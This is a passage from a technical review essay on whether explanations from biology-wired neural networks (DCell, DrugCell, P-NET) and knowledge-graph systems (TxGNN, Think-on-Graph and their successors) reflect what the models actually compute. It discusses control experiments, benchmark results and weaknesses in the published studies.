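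To find out which process failed, a biologist can compare each group's state with its state in unmodified yeast and list the terms that changed most. *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine* (2020), a review, calls the associations found this way "putative". This caution is sensible because a group's state, like the activation of a labelled neuron, can change without affecting the prediction. A better check is to restore the DNA repair group to its normal state, leave the lower groups as they are, and recompute growth. If the predicted growth recovers, the prediction depended on that group.

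DCell's wiring guarantees that a deletion of RAD57 can influence the prediction only through the terms to which biologists have assigned the gene and the terms above them. Labels added after training can't guarantee this. But if RAD57 also had an undiscovered role in some other process, training would have to fit that role's effect on growth through the known terms, and the explanation would wrongly attribute the effect to DNA repair.

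To find which processes matter across many genotypes, Ma and colleagues also scored each term's importance by how much better its state predicted growth than the states of its child terms did. About a fifth of the terms (484) accounted for 80% of the total importance.

### What the wiring costs in accuracy

Ma and colleagues report that DCell predicts growth nearly as accurately as laboratory observations. According to the 2020 review, DCell performs about as well on this task as a neural network without the ontology's constraints.

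DCell's successor, DrugCell, gives a similar result with more published detail. Kuenzi, Park and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Predicting Drug Response and Synergy Using a Deep Learning Model*. DrugCell predicts how strongly a drug affects human cancer cells. One branch takes the mutations in 3,008 genes as input and has six neurons for each of 2,086 biological processes from the Gene Ontology. The other is an ordinary neural network that processes the drug's chemical structure. They trained DrugCell on 509,294 pairs of a drug and a cell line (cells descended from one tumour and grown in the laboratory).

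The correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.80 over all combinations. But much of that correlation probably comes from differences between drugs, since some kill most cells and others kill few. For a single drug, where the model has to predict which cell lines respond, the median correlation was only 0.37 (range −0.29 to 0.83). Elastic net, a standard regression method, had a median of 0.35, and a network given only the drug and the tissue had 0.18. An ordinary network with the same numbers of neurons, layers and connections as DrugCell did not differ significantly from it in performance.

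Building the ontology's structure into a network can make it perform worse on other tasks. DeepGO used the hierarchy of the Gene Ontology to predict what proteins do, but its developers later got better results from a network that ignored the hierarchy.

Giving DCell a false ontology is a better test of whether the biology in its wiring matters than comparing it with an ordinary network, which differs from DCell in other ways too. DCell's developers ran this test. The university's press release, *How a yeast cell helps crack open the 'black box'* (2018), reports that the virtual cell "knows" the new arrangement isn't biologically possible, meaning that the network works less well when its wiring doesn't match the biology. This is evidence that the Gene Ontology contains information that helps to predict yeast growth. It is weaker evidence that each group of neurons does what its name suggests,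 since grouping related genes together could help the network even if the groups compute something else.

### Taking the explanations to the laboratory

Kuenzi and colleagues tested some of DrugCell's explanations in experiments. For paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug that acts on the cell's internal skeleton, many of the highest-scoring processes involved metabolism, including the response to glucose. They therefore treated lung cancer cells with paclitaxel and a drug that blocks glucose breakdown, and the combination worked substantially better than either drug alone. Combinations suggested by a conventional analysis of gene activity failed.

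This result is useful because the explanation led to an experiment that researchers might not otherwise have tried, but it is less convincing as a test of the explanation. The next process on the list concerned ubiquitin, a tag that marks proteins for destruction, and a drug that interferes with that process made paclitaxel less effective. Kuenzi and colleagues interpret this as consistent with the model too. If both a stronger and a weaker effect count as support, the importance score predicts only that the drugs will interact in some way, which is easier to confirm than a prediction about the direction of the effect.

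They also compared the states of DrugCell's groups with independent measurements of proteins in the same cells, and most groups correlated well with the matching measurements. For example, the state of the group for regulation of the MAPK cascade, a chain of growth signals, correlated with the chemical activation of two proteins in that chain. This comes closer to testing whether the groups represent the processes they are named after. However, this group's inputs include mutations in genes such as BRAF, which are known to activate the cascade, so even a crude summary of the inputs might show the same correlation. It would help to know how well the input mutations predict the protein measurements without the network.

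### Importance scores that change or follow the wiring

The problems with such explanations have been studied best in P-NET, a network published in 2021 that predicts whether a prostate cancer has spread. Its neurons represent genes and pathways (sets of molecules that work together), with the pathways taken from the curated database Reactome. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained P-NET 50 times on the same data from 1,013 patients, changing only the random starting weights. The new networks predicted about as well as the original, and many importance scores stayed similar, but others changed noticeably. In two of the six layers, the most important pathway in the published network ranked second in the new ones.

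DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was much less stable. Correlations between the scores from different training runs ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. At −0.98, retraining almost exactly reversed which parts of the network scored high and which scored low. A toxicologist who trained DTox only once could not detect this.

Averaging over many runs reduces random variation, but Esser-Skala and Fortelny also found a bias that averaging can't remove. They gave P-NET artificial data in which every gene perfectly predicted whether the cancer had spread. Because all the genes were equally informative, any differences in importance had to come from the network's connections. Some pathways still scored much higher than others, and the pattern was the same from run to run.

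They then tested the opposite extreme by assigning the labels "spread" and "not spread" to the real patients at random. The networks had nothing to learn and did no better than guessing on new patients. Yet the importance scores were again reproducible, about as large as the real ones, and correlated with them at 0.48. A pathway can therefore get a high score in a network that has learned nothing about cancer.

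Pathways that receive information from many others, directly or through intermediate steps, tended to get high scores. P-NET already corrects for the number of direct connections, but this was not enough to remove the bias.

They correct for this by subtracting the average score under random labels from the average score under real ones. In the gene layer, the gene for the androgen receptor, a well-known driver of prostate cancer, kept a high score. TP53, a gene involved in many cancers, ended up below zero, which Esser-Skala and Fortelny take to mean that its importance came from the network's wiring. That may go too far, because TP53 mutations are much more common in prostate cancers that have spread. A corrected score below zero shows that the original score isn't good evidence of TP53's importance, but the gene may still matter.

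Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET on four types of cancer. The uncorrected scores were suspiciously similar across types, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.83, and the correction reduced these to between −0.02 and 0.47. They conclude that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer. This is plausible, but random noise would also lower the correlations. One way to check is to compute the corrected scores separately for two halves of the patients with one type of cancer. If the scores reflect the cancer rather than noise, they should agree between the halves.

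Few developers had run such checks. Of 25 similar models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, one had been trained repeatedly and one had been compared with networks trained on shuffled labels. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a critical review from July 2025, still lists unstable interpretations as a problem. It mentions several common ways to stabilize training, such as switching off random neurons or allowing only positive weights. These may make the scores more consistent, but the experiment with random labels shows that consistent scores can still be wrong.

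### Random pathways that predict as well as real ones

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, ran the false-ontology test on a much larger scale. They took 15 published models that use biological pathways, including P-NET, and replaced the real pathways with random ones. In the models wired from pathways, each pathway kept the same number of genes, but the genes were picked at random. They trained both versions of each model 20 times on different splits of the data. These are six of the results (higher is better on every measure):

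| Model | Task | Measure | Real pathways | Random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Has a prostate cancer spread? | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| DeepKEGG | Will a cancer return? | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| BINN | Type of disease, from proteins | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.937 to 0.958 |
| PathDNN | Response to a drug | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
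| MPVNN | Survival with cancer | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |

The ranges cover different ways of randomising the same model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. None of the 15 models did significantly better with real pathways, and three (DeepKEGG, PathDNN and MPVNN) did significantly better with random ones. Those three results are somewhat doubtful because the 20 splits reuse the same patients and so aren't independent. The failure to find any advantage for real pathways is more convincing, especially because Caranzano and colleagues used settings chosen for the real versions, which should have favoured them.

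They attribute the models' success to sparsity, meaning that each neuron has few connections. A sparse network has fewer weights to learn, which helps when there are thousands of genes and only a few hundred patients. The 2025 review reports that PINNet, which is wired from biological knowledge, beat networks built without that knowledge. But PINNet does equally well with random wiring, so the biology probably doesn't explain its advantage.

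The random versions even picked out many of the same genes. Among DeepKEGG's 100 most important features, 21 were already linked to tumours in the version with real pathways and 20 in the random version. This can happen because both versions receive the same genes as input and can learn which ones are useful. Finding known disease genes is therefore no evidence that a model's pathways are meaningful. A model can predict equally well when its "cell death" neuron receives a random set of genes and the label is therefore false.

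DCell was not among the 15 models, and in its own test it did better with the real ontology than with a false one. The difference may be due to the data. DCell learned largely from yeast with two genes deleted, where it matters a great deal whether the two genes work together. In a tumour, thousands of genes vary at once, many of them together, so a random set of genes may contain much of the same information as a real pathway. Running Caranzano and colleagues' procedure on DCell, with many random ontologies, would show how large its advantage is.

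*From Latent to Blatant Space* (Lieftinck, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a more recent network wired from the Gene Ontology, which compresses the activity of 1,000 genes and then reconstructs it. On data from 9,797 tumours, this network also performed better with the real ontology than with random wiring that kept the same number of connections, reconstructing gene activity more accurately. When only the compressing half followed the ontology and the reconstructing half was an ordinary network, it matched a fully ordinary network despite having fewer weights. But the randomly wired version seemed slightly better at separating types of cancer in the compressed data.

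Lieftinck found that the same terms tended to be strongly active for a given cancer in each training run, but the sign of the activity could flip between runs, so a user can't tell from a negative value whether a process is suppressed. He also tried letting the network add connections that the Gene Ontology lacks, which lowered the error further. The added connections help with gaps in the ontology, but they remove the guarantee that a gene's influence travels only along known routes.

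Researchers are still developing P-NET. *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* (April 2026) adds a layer for the proteins that switch genes on and off. It finds that P-NET and other sparse networks predict the spread of prostate cancer about as well as traditional methods, such as random forests. It also measures how much the 20 most important genes vary between runs, which studies in this field almost never did a few years earlier.

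### Does the DNA repair group compute DNA repair?

A group of neurons named after a process does not necessarily represent that process. The process determines which genes can affect the group, but training can produce any state that helps predict growth. With 20 or more neurons, DCell's DNA repair group could encode which gene is missing, or how sick cells without that gene usually are, without encoding how well the cell repairs its DNA.

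Yeast is a good organism for testing this, because researchers can delete genes cheaply and measure many processes directly. They could expose strains absent from DCell's training data to ultraviolet light and measure how much of the damage remains a few hours later. If the group represents repair, its state should predict these measurements better than a simple model based on the same deleted genes, and better than the same group in a network trained on shuffled growth data.

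Even a good prediction would show only that the group's state contains information about repair. To test whether the network uses that state as a measure of repair capacity, researchers could take two strains that repair DNA equally well but lack different genes, and swap the states of their DNA repair groups inside the network. If it does, the predicted growth of both strains should barely change. If the predictions change a lot, the group must be passing on something else. Swapping states between a strain with good repair and one with poor repair should shift the predictions by about as much as restoring repair changes growth in the laboratory. This second comparison is harder because most genes have more than one function and few laboratory treatments restore repair alone. The test would also have to be repeated on several retrained networks, because a group might represent repair in one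 and something else in another.

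## TxGNN: explaining drug predictions with paths in a medical knowledge graph

Whereas DCell takes its wiring from an ontology, TxGNN uses the facts in a knowledge graph to suggest new uses for existing drugs. Doctors have found many such uses by luck. Thalidomide, for example, began as a remedy for morning sickness and later became a treatment for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes a more systematic search. Given a disease, TxGNN ranks 7,957 drugs by how likely each is to treat it and shows paths through the graph to explain its predictions.

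The task is a form of link prediction, which means estimating which missing triples in a knowledge graph are probably true. Here the missing triples have the form "drug, indicated for, disease". TxGNN learns statistical patterns from known triples, so its predictions are scored guesses, whereas a reasoner could add a triple only if the axioms entailed it. The graph has about 8 million edges among 123,527 nodes, including drugs, diseases, proteins and biological processes. It contains 9,388 indications and 30,675 contraindications (drugs that patients with a disease should avoid), but 92% of its 17,080 diseases have no indicated drug.

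### How neighbours become a prediction

TxGNN is a graph neural network, a network that computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each node from the vectors of its neighbours. Researchers call these vectors embeddings. They start out random, and each layer of the network updates them:

1. For each neighbour j of a node, TxGNN computes a message, W(r) · h(j). Here h(j) is the neighbour's current vector, and W(r) is a table of weights for the relation r that joins the two nodes.
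2. It averages the messages from all neighbours with the same relation.
3. It adds these averages to the node's old vector.

After two layers, a disease's vector depends on its genes and on the drugs that target them. Because of the averaging, a single gene affects the vector much more if the disease has two known genes than if it has 200.

TxGNN then scores a drug and a disease by multiplying their vectors position by position, together with a third vector, w(r), for the relation in question:

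```
s = Σ h(disease) · w(r) · h(drug)      over all positions in the vectors
p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))
```

Suppose the vectors had only two positions, (2, −1) for the disease and (1.5, 0.5) for the drug. For indications, if w is (1, 1), then s is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and p is 0.92. For contraindications, if w is (−1, 1), then s is −3.5 and p is 0.03. No position stands for a particular gene or process, so nobody can tell from these numbers the reason for either prediction.

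Training also requires false examples, which link-prediction systems usually create by sampling triples that are not in the graph. This conflicts with the open-world assumption, because a missing triple might describe an undiscovered treatment, though most of the sampled triples are probably false.

A disease that researchers have barely studied has an uninformative vector, so TxGNN borrows from similar diseases. It counts how many genes, symptoms, exposures and related diseases two diseases share, and averages the vectors of the most similar ones, giving closer matches more weight. It then mixes the result with the disease's own vector:

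```
new h = c · h(similar diseases) + (1 − c) · h(disease)
c     = 0.7 · exp(−0.7 · n) + 0.2
```

Here n is the number of connections the disease already has. With no connections, c is 0.9, so nine tenths of the weight falls on other diseases. With five, c is 0.22, and it never drops below 0.2.

### How well TxGNN predicts

Huang and colleagues hid some known drug–disease pairs and tested whether TxGNN could recover them. They measured AUPRC, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when a model finds true pairs without including many false ones. When the diseases had other known drugs, TxGNN scored 0.913 on indications and the best of eight rival methods scored 0.873. When Huang and colleagues hid every drug for the test diseases, TxGNN beat the best rival by 19.0% on indications and 23.9% on contraindications. (The paper's abstract gives 49.2% and 35.1%, without explaining the difference.)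 In the hardest test, which also removed some of the biological facts, TxGNN's advantage on indications ranged from 0.5% to 59.3% across nine groups of diseases.

These tests use treatments that were already known. Huang and colleagues also looked at ten drug approvals made after the graph's cut-off date. TxGNN ranked two of the ten drugs in the top 5%, which is about 400 drugs if the ranking covers all 7,957.

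They then compared TxGNN's suggestions with the records of 1.27 million adults in a New York health system. For each drug and disease, they computed a log odds ratio, which is zero if patients with the disease take the drug no more often than others do. TxGNN's top new suggestions averaged 2.26, approved treatments 2.92 and the bottom half of its ranking about 1.09. Doctors therefore seem to prescribe some of the suggestions already. But even the bottom half averaged well above zero, so the measure must also reflect other things, such as drugs for conditions that often accompany the disease.

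A model can score well on hidden pairs and still include many unsupported drugs in its top ten predictions. XAIPath, a similar system from *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks*, reached an AUPRC of 0.916 on its test data. When its developers manually checked the top ten predictions for 15 diseases, they found an existing association for 31.3% and no reported association for 51.3%. Some of the predictions with no reported association may be real discoveries, but laboratories can't test them all, so an explanation would be useful if it helped experts choose which ones to test.

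### Finding the edges that matter

TxGNN's explanations are post-hoc. To produce them, Huang and colleagues adapted GraphMask, a method first developed for language processing:

1. They train TxGNN and then leave its weights alone.
2. For each edge in each layer, a small extra network takes the messages of the two nodes and computes a score between 0 and 1.
3. If the score is 0.5 or lower, the program replaces the message with a stand-in vector, which is the same for every edge of that relation in that layer.
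4. Training adjusts the extra network to replace as many messages as possible while keeping the new prediction, p̂, close to the original, p.
5. The program assembles the surviving edges between the drug and the disease into path explanations.

The fourth step balances two aims:

```
minimise   (number of edges kept) + λ · ( (p̂ − p)² − β )
```

β is the change in the prediction that Huang and colleagues tolerate, and training raises λ when the change exceeds it. An edge with a stand-in has not vanished completely. The stand-in still enters the average, so the vector retains the information that the disease has some neighbour of that kind, but not which one.

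### A path from a kidney disorder to amyl nitrite

One of the paper's examples is NSIAD, a rare disorder in which a mutation in the gene AVPR2 upsets the body's balance of water and sodium. TxGNN ranked amyl nitrite, a drug that widens blood vessels, among its top five candidates, with a score of 0.995. The explainer produced this path:

```
NSIAD — AVPR2 — congestive heart failure — NPR1 — amyl nitrite
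```

AVPR2 helps the body retain water, and patients with heart failure also retain too much fluid. The product of the NPR1 gene increases water excretion. On this basis, Huang and colleagues suggest that amyl nitrite might counteract the faulty AVPR2 if it makes NPR1 more active.

The path leaves out much of this reasoning. Each of the first three edges records only that a disease and a gene are associated, and the last records only that the drug and the gene are connected. A drug that blocked NPR1 could have the same path, even though it might make the patient worse. As in the warfarin example, human readers supply the missing steps.

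The last edge may also be wrong. Pharmacologists usually attribute the effect of amyl nitrite to nitric oxide, which activates a different enzyme that makes the same product as NPR1, so a source database may have confused the two enzymes. The drug's effect also lasts only minutes, so it would be an awkward treatment for a lifelong disorder. The path is useful because it lets an expert raise such objections, which a score of 0.995 alone does not.

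Huang and colleagues found medical evidence that fits this path and two others. This evidence would be more convincing if experts had also tried to interpret paths to drugs that TxGNN ranked low, without knowing the ranks. The graph has 65 edges for every node, so short paths probably join most drugs to most diseases, and a knowledgeable reader can think of a plausible medical explanation for many of them.

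### What twelve experts did with the paths

Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, of which 12 were correct. They saw some predictions with paths and some with only TxGNN's confidence score:

| | Score only | With paths |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 54% | 79% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Average time per prediction | 18 seconds | 58 seconds |

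The paper reports a 46% relative increase in accuracy, which is an absolute increase of 25 percentage points and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The study's 192 judgements also covered two other displays of the explanations, so each expert judged just four predictions with paths and four without. In total, 38 of 48 judgements were correct with paths, compared with 26 of 48 without.

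The paths clearly increased trust. Eleven of the 12 experts agreed that the predictions with explanations were valuable, and eight were unwilling to rely on predictions without them. It is less clear whether the paths helped the experts tell good predictions from bad ones. Accepting all 16 predictions would have given 75% accuracy, close to the 79% the experts reached with paths. Their improvement from 54% without paths could therefore come largely from accepting more of TxGNN's predictions.

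The main results don't show whether paths led experts to accept wrong predictions, because they combine right and wrong predictions in one accuracy figure. Huang and colleagues report that paths made experts more confident in correct predictions, but the crucial comparison is with their confidence in the four wrong ones. There is some evidence that the experts didn't accept predictions blindly. They spent three times as long on predictions with paths, and in interviews they described checking predictions against their own knowledge first. A better study would use equal numbers of right and wrong predictions and report how often experts accepted each kind. It could also show some experts a path from an unrelated prediction, to test whether any plausible chain of genes has the same effect.

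### Does TxGNN depend on the paths?

Huang and colleagues tested the explainer by keeping only the edges that scored above 0.5, on average 14.9% of the graph. TxGNN's AUPRC fell only from 0.890 to 0.886. When they kept only the other edges, it fell to 0.628. They also altered the graph at random and found that the explainer's scores were more stable than those of three other methods.

This is good evidence that the high-scoring edges, as a group, affect the trained network's predictions. But 14.9% of the graph is about 1.2 million edges, and an expert sees only a tiny fraction of them. The test does not show that the four edges between NSIAD and amyl nitrite affected that prediction. To check this, one could mask just those four, recompute the score, and do the same for an equally plausible path that the explainer discarded.

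The path explanations are particularly open to doubt for rare diseases, because much of a rare disease's vector may come from similar diseases. This borrowing is not an edge in the graph, so it can't appear on a path. Huang and colleagues also report that TxGNN still predicted well when they masked the graph around a disease. This is reassuring about the predictions, but it suggests that TxGNN can sometimes predict well without the edges next to the disease, where every path begins.

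Another way to test an explanation is to delete its triples from the training data and train the model again. Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, define two kinds of explanation in these terms:

- A necessary explanation is the smallest set of training triples whose removal, after retraining, worsens the prediction's rank the most.
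- A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of training triples that, when a model trains on them alone, changes the prediction's rank the least.

Sufficient explanations are hard to test because a model can't learn meaningful vectors from a handful of triples. Some researchers instead attach the triples to another entity and check whether the prediction carries over. Lonardi and colleagues show that this test can return an incomplete explanation. In their example, a path through Île-de-France and France explains why Paris is in Europe, but the test returns only the first step, that Paris is in Île-de-France.

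For necessary explanations, they compared several methods on 50 predictions that a standard embedding model had ranked first. The dataset consisted of 310,116 triples of general knowledge, not medicine, including those set aside for validation and testing. After deleting the explanations and retraining, they obtained these results:

| Method | Triples deleted per prediction | Predictions still ranked first |
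|---|---|---|
| Kelpie, up to four triples | 3.92 | 72% |
| Kelpie, one triple | 1 | 78% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 80% |
| AnyBURL Explainer | 1 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 96% |

Most predictions thus held after Lonardi and colleagues deleted the triples that supposedly explained them. The changes that did occur are hard to attribute, because they deleted all 50 explanations at once and report no control run with random deletions.

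If a prediction survives retraining without the triples in its explanation, the explanation may still be faithful. The original model may have used the deleted triples, and the new one may have learned the same answer from others, much as a conclusion in SNOMED CT can have several justifications. Masking is the right test for finding out why TxGNN suggested amyl nitrite, because it tests what a particular trained network uses. Retraining tests which triples a model needs to learn the prediction, so it is the way to check whether the suggestion would survive the correction of a doubtful triple.

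Lonardi and colleagues also argue that researchers should judge explanations on both length and effect. If deleting one triple moves a prediction from first place to 16th, and deleting two moves it to 31st, neither explanation is better on both measures. Kelpie's larger effect in the table required almost four times as many triples. They recommend reporting the average change in rank along with the length. They also recommend looking at individual predictions, because most of CRIAGE's average change came from a single prediction. *GRainsaCK* (2025), a software library for benchmarking explanations of link predictions, may make such comparisons easier to repeat.

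Even an explanation that passes these tests is only about the model. Lonardi and colleagues point out that if a triple about two interacting drugs improves a treatment's score, only a laboratory experiment can show whether the interaction improves the treatment itself.

### Well-studied diseases get richer explanations

A path can contain only edges already in the graph, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that rare diseases have few. Their interface shows as many as 20 paths of a single type between depression and one drug, while the printed explanation for NSIAD is a single chain. The larger number partly reflects how many researchers have studied depression, so it is not necessarily stronger evidence.

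Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim warn in their critical review *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* (October 2026) that an explanation can be faithful to a model and still reflect little more than how many connections a node has or how heavily researchers have studied it. Congestive heart failure may be such a node. It is common and has many known genes, so it can connect many diseases to many drugs. If TxGNN relies on it for that reason, a path through it would reveal little about NSIAD, even if the path is faithful to the model.

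Biomedical databases make this harder to detect because they often mix experimental results with statements that programs extracted from articles or predicted. Allemailem and colleagues recommend measuring predictions and explanations separately for each kind of source, but they ran no models to test their proposed framework. They also list no biomedical evaluation of GraphMask, even though they discuss TxGNN, which uses it.

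One could measure the bias by randomly rewiring the graph while keeping each node's number of edges, and retraining TxGNN. If the same nodes still dominated the explanations, their prominence would come from their number of connections rather than the biology. A similar control exposed the bias in P-NET's importance scores.

Allemailem and colleagues report that US and European drug regulators published ten principles for AI in drug development in January 2026, in which they ask for enough information about a model's intended use, limits and uncertainty. The regulators do not require a complete account of the mechanism. For TxGNN, it would help to show next to each path how many edges the disease has, where the path's edges came from, and how much of the disease's vector came from other diseases.

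### Using paths to compute the prediction

Other systems don't need a mask because they predict directly from paths. *molIEreVIS*, which presents a tool for examining the evidence behind drug predictions, distinguishes these systems from programs that trace paths after a graph neural network has made its prediction. XG4Repo, the system in *Explainable drug repurposing via path based knowledge graph completion*, uses rules about paths to predict which diseases a compound could treat. For example, a rule might be that a compound treats a disease if it binds the product of a gene associated with that disease. XG4Repo shows which rules support each prediction and how important each one is.

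Like Inquire's chains, these explanations are faithful because the rules they show are the ones that produced the prediction. The rules are still statistical regularities with many exceptions, and they can rest on a wrong triple, as TxGNN's predictions can. But someone who corrects the edge between amyl nitrite and NPR1 can list every prediction that used it, whereas with TxGNN they would have to retrain the network and see what changed.

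## Think-on-Graph and its successors: language models that search a knowledge graph

Like XG4Repo, Think-on-Graph follows paths through the graph to an answer, but a language model chooses the paths and writes the answer. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) argues that this makes language models more accountable, because users can read the path and correct a wrong triple on it. The argument works only if the answer came from the path and not from the model's parametric knowledge.

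### How the search works

Think-on-Graph needs no training. It consists of prompts for a language model and a few fixed queries, so it works with different models and graphs. With the default settings, a search goes like this:

1. The model picks out the entities named in the question. Each one starts a path.
2. A query lists all the relations attached to those entities, and the model keeps the three that look most relevant.
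3. Another query fetches the entities at the other end of these relations. The model again keeps the best three, so there are never more than three paths.
4. The model judges whether the paths contain enough evidence. If they do, it writes an answer from them. If not, the search goes one hop further.
5. If three hops haven't produced enough evidence, the model answers from its parametric knowledge alone.

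This is a beam search, which keeps only the N best candidates at each step. If D is the maximum number of hops, a question takes at most 2ND + D + 1 calls to the model, or 22 when N and D are both 3.

In Sun and colleagues' main example, the model has to name the majority party in the country whose capital is Canberra. The first hop leads to Australia and the second to its prime minister, Anthony Albanese. The graph has no "majority party" relation, so the model adds Albanese's party from its parametric knowledge. Sun and colleagues present this as a strength, and it does help accuracy, but the path only partly explains the answer because it leaves out the last step, from Albanese to his party.

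Think-on-Graph was tested on several benchmarks, including ComplexWebQuestions, whose questions often require following several links in the graph or contain extra conditions. The facts come from Freebase, a public knowledge graph discontinued in 2016. GPT-4 answered 46.0% of the questions correctly when it reasoned step by step without a graph, and 69.5% with the better of two versions of Think-on-Graph. The search evidently found useful facts, but since GPT-4 could answer nearly half the questions without it, many of the answers that came with a path may not have depended on that path.

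The other version, which continued the search from randomly chosen entities instead of letting the model choose, scored 67.6%. (The paper's tables are inconsistent about which version got which score.) The difference is surprisingly small if the reasoning depends on the entities along a path. Part of the reason may be that many relations lead to only one entity, so there is nothing to choose.

Sun and colleagues also show how a user could repair the graph. When asked for the spring training stadium of the baseball team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic, the system gave the outdated answer "Bright House Field". The user could follow the path to the outdated triple and replace it, but should then ask the question again, because the old name may also be in the model's weights.

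### Planning the path first

In *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023), the model writes a plan before the graph is searched. The plan consists only of relations, such as "winner, then worked with". A program retrieves paths in the graph that match the plan, and a language model reasons over them to reach an answer. The model never has to choose among individual entities during the search, but it needs training to learn which relations the graph contains.

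A plan can also describe a path that doesn't exist in the graph. *KG-TRACES* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that plans in a similar way. None of the system's three best plans could be followed from the entity in the question for 32.7% of the test questions in ComplexWebQuestions and 11.5% of those in WebQSP, an easier benchmark.

### Losing 94 of 97 Oscar winners

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) shows two weaknesses of searches like Think-on-Graph with a question that asks for American directors who have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar.

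The first hop leads from the award to 97 winners. Think-on-Graph keeps three and drops the other 94 before looking up any directors, so it can't find any director who worked only with the dropped actors. The model also has little basis for its choice, since nothing in the question favours one winner over another. Some entities in Freebase don't have a readable name, such as Adrien Brody, who appears only as "m.0f4vbz" in Liu and colleagues' example.

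The usual score doesn't reflect this loss, because a question counts as correct if at least one of the system's answers is on the benchmark's list. A system that finds only Steven Spielberg scores as well as one that finds every director.

The second weakness is that once the search has reached some directors, the model may decide which of them are American from its parametric knowledge instead of looking it up. Liu and colleagues give the example of Tom Hooper, a British director whom a model might take for an American. The path to Hooper would be accurate, since he directed the film that won Colin Firth the Oscar. A user who checked every triple on the path would find nothing wrong, because the judgment about Hooper's nationality isn't on it.

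### Running both steps as queries

Liu and colleagues' own method, Compositional Chain-of-Relations, has the model choose relations and leaves the entities to a query. The model builds a main chain one relation at a time, and goes back if a relation turns out to be wrong. At each step it answers up to two questions: is the chain correct and complete, and if it isn't complete, do the entities at its end have the type that the question asks for? Here the chain "winner, worked with" ends at directors, which is the right type, but the word "American" is still unaccounted for. The model therefore builds a second chain for this constraint. A program combines both chains into one SPARQL query, which looks roughly like this:

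```
SELECT DISTINCT ?director WHERE {
  :BestActorOscar  :winner       ?actor .
  ?actor           :workedWith   ?director .
  ?director        :nationality  :UnitedStates .
}
```

All 97 winners can fill the gap "?actor", so none are lost. The query excludes Hooper because of his recorded nationality, regardless of what the model has stored about him. As with Inquire's chains, the explanation is faithful because the query shown to the user produced the list.

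The query can still fail to match the question, because a language model chose the relations. It also makes a closed-world assumption, so it omits a director without warning if the graph doesn't record their nationality. It finds no entailments unless a logical reasoner is involved, as in the next case.

If the model can't build the second chain, it falls back on its parametric knowledge to filter the directors. If the main chain also fails, it answers the question without the graph, as Think-on-Graph does after its last hop. The system logs which of these happened.

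Another of Liu and colleagues' examples shows how gaps in the graph can affect the answer to such a query. The question is which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. Think-on-Graph answered "University of Washington" after 32 calls to the model. Plan-on-Graph, a 2024 method that plans its route in advance and corrects it along the way, gave the same answer after 30 calls. The new method took six calls. It found eight teams that Robinson had played for and narrowed them to Washington Huskies football, the benchmark's answer. But Robinson also played basketball for the university and is much better known for that. The university's teams share the song, so the basketball team fits the question too. It is probably missing from the answer because the graph links the song only to the football team.

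### What the grounding rate measures

Liu and colleagues also propose a measure of how far a system's answers come from the graph, called the Knowledge Grounded Rate. An answer scores 1 if queries alone produced it, 0.5 if queries supplied candidates and the model made the final decision, and 0 if it came from the model alone. The rate is the average, multiplied by 100. These are the results on ComplexWebQuestions with GPT-4.1-mini, where F1 rewards a system for finding all the expected answers and no others:

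| Method | Grounding rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning without a graph | 0.0 | 35.2 |
| Think-on-Graph | 30.3 | 41.2 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 37.1 | 42.2 |
| Compositional Chain-of-Relations | 69.1 | 57.8 |

Under these definitions, a rate of 30.3 means that between 39% and 70% of Think-on-Graph's answers came from the model alone, depending on how many of the other answers scored 0.5. That is a large share for a system promoted as letting users trace its answers. The ranking was the same with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

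However, this measure comes from the same paper as the winning method, and it suits that method. A full point requires that the model make no judgement in the last step, which is what the second chain was designed to achieve. Removing this chain lowered the rate from 69.1 to 49.8, but part of that drop follows from the definition, because filtering by the model earns only half a point. The fall in F1 from 57.8 to 52.0 is more informative because it doesn't depend on how the rate is defined, and it suggests that looking up the constraint improves the answers.

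The rate records which stage produced an answer, not whether the answer is right or the chain fits the question. A query for directors born in America would earn a full point even if the question was about where they live. Liu and colleagues also multiply the rate by F1 to get a score called "Faithful-F1". But because they multiply two averages, a system can get the same score whether its grounded answers are all wrong and its ungrounded answers all right, or the reverse.

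### Right answers from wrong paths

A path can also end at the right answer for the wrong reason. Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, give the example of a question about the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild:

```
Intended:  Gregory –child→ Vrtanes –child→ Husik –canonization status→ saint
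Shortcut:  Gregory –canonization status→ saint
```

Gregory is also a saint, so the shortcut gives the right answer without mentioning the grandchild. One way to detect this is path edit distance, the number of triples one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the system's path into the intended path. Here it is 3, because the shortcut contains none of the three intended triples.

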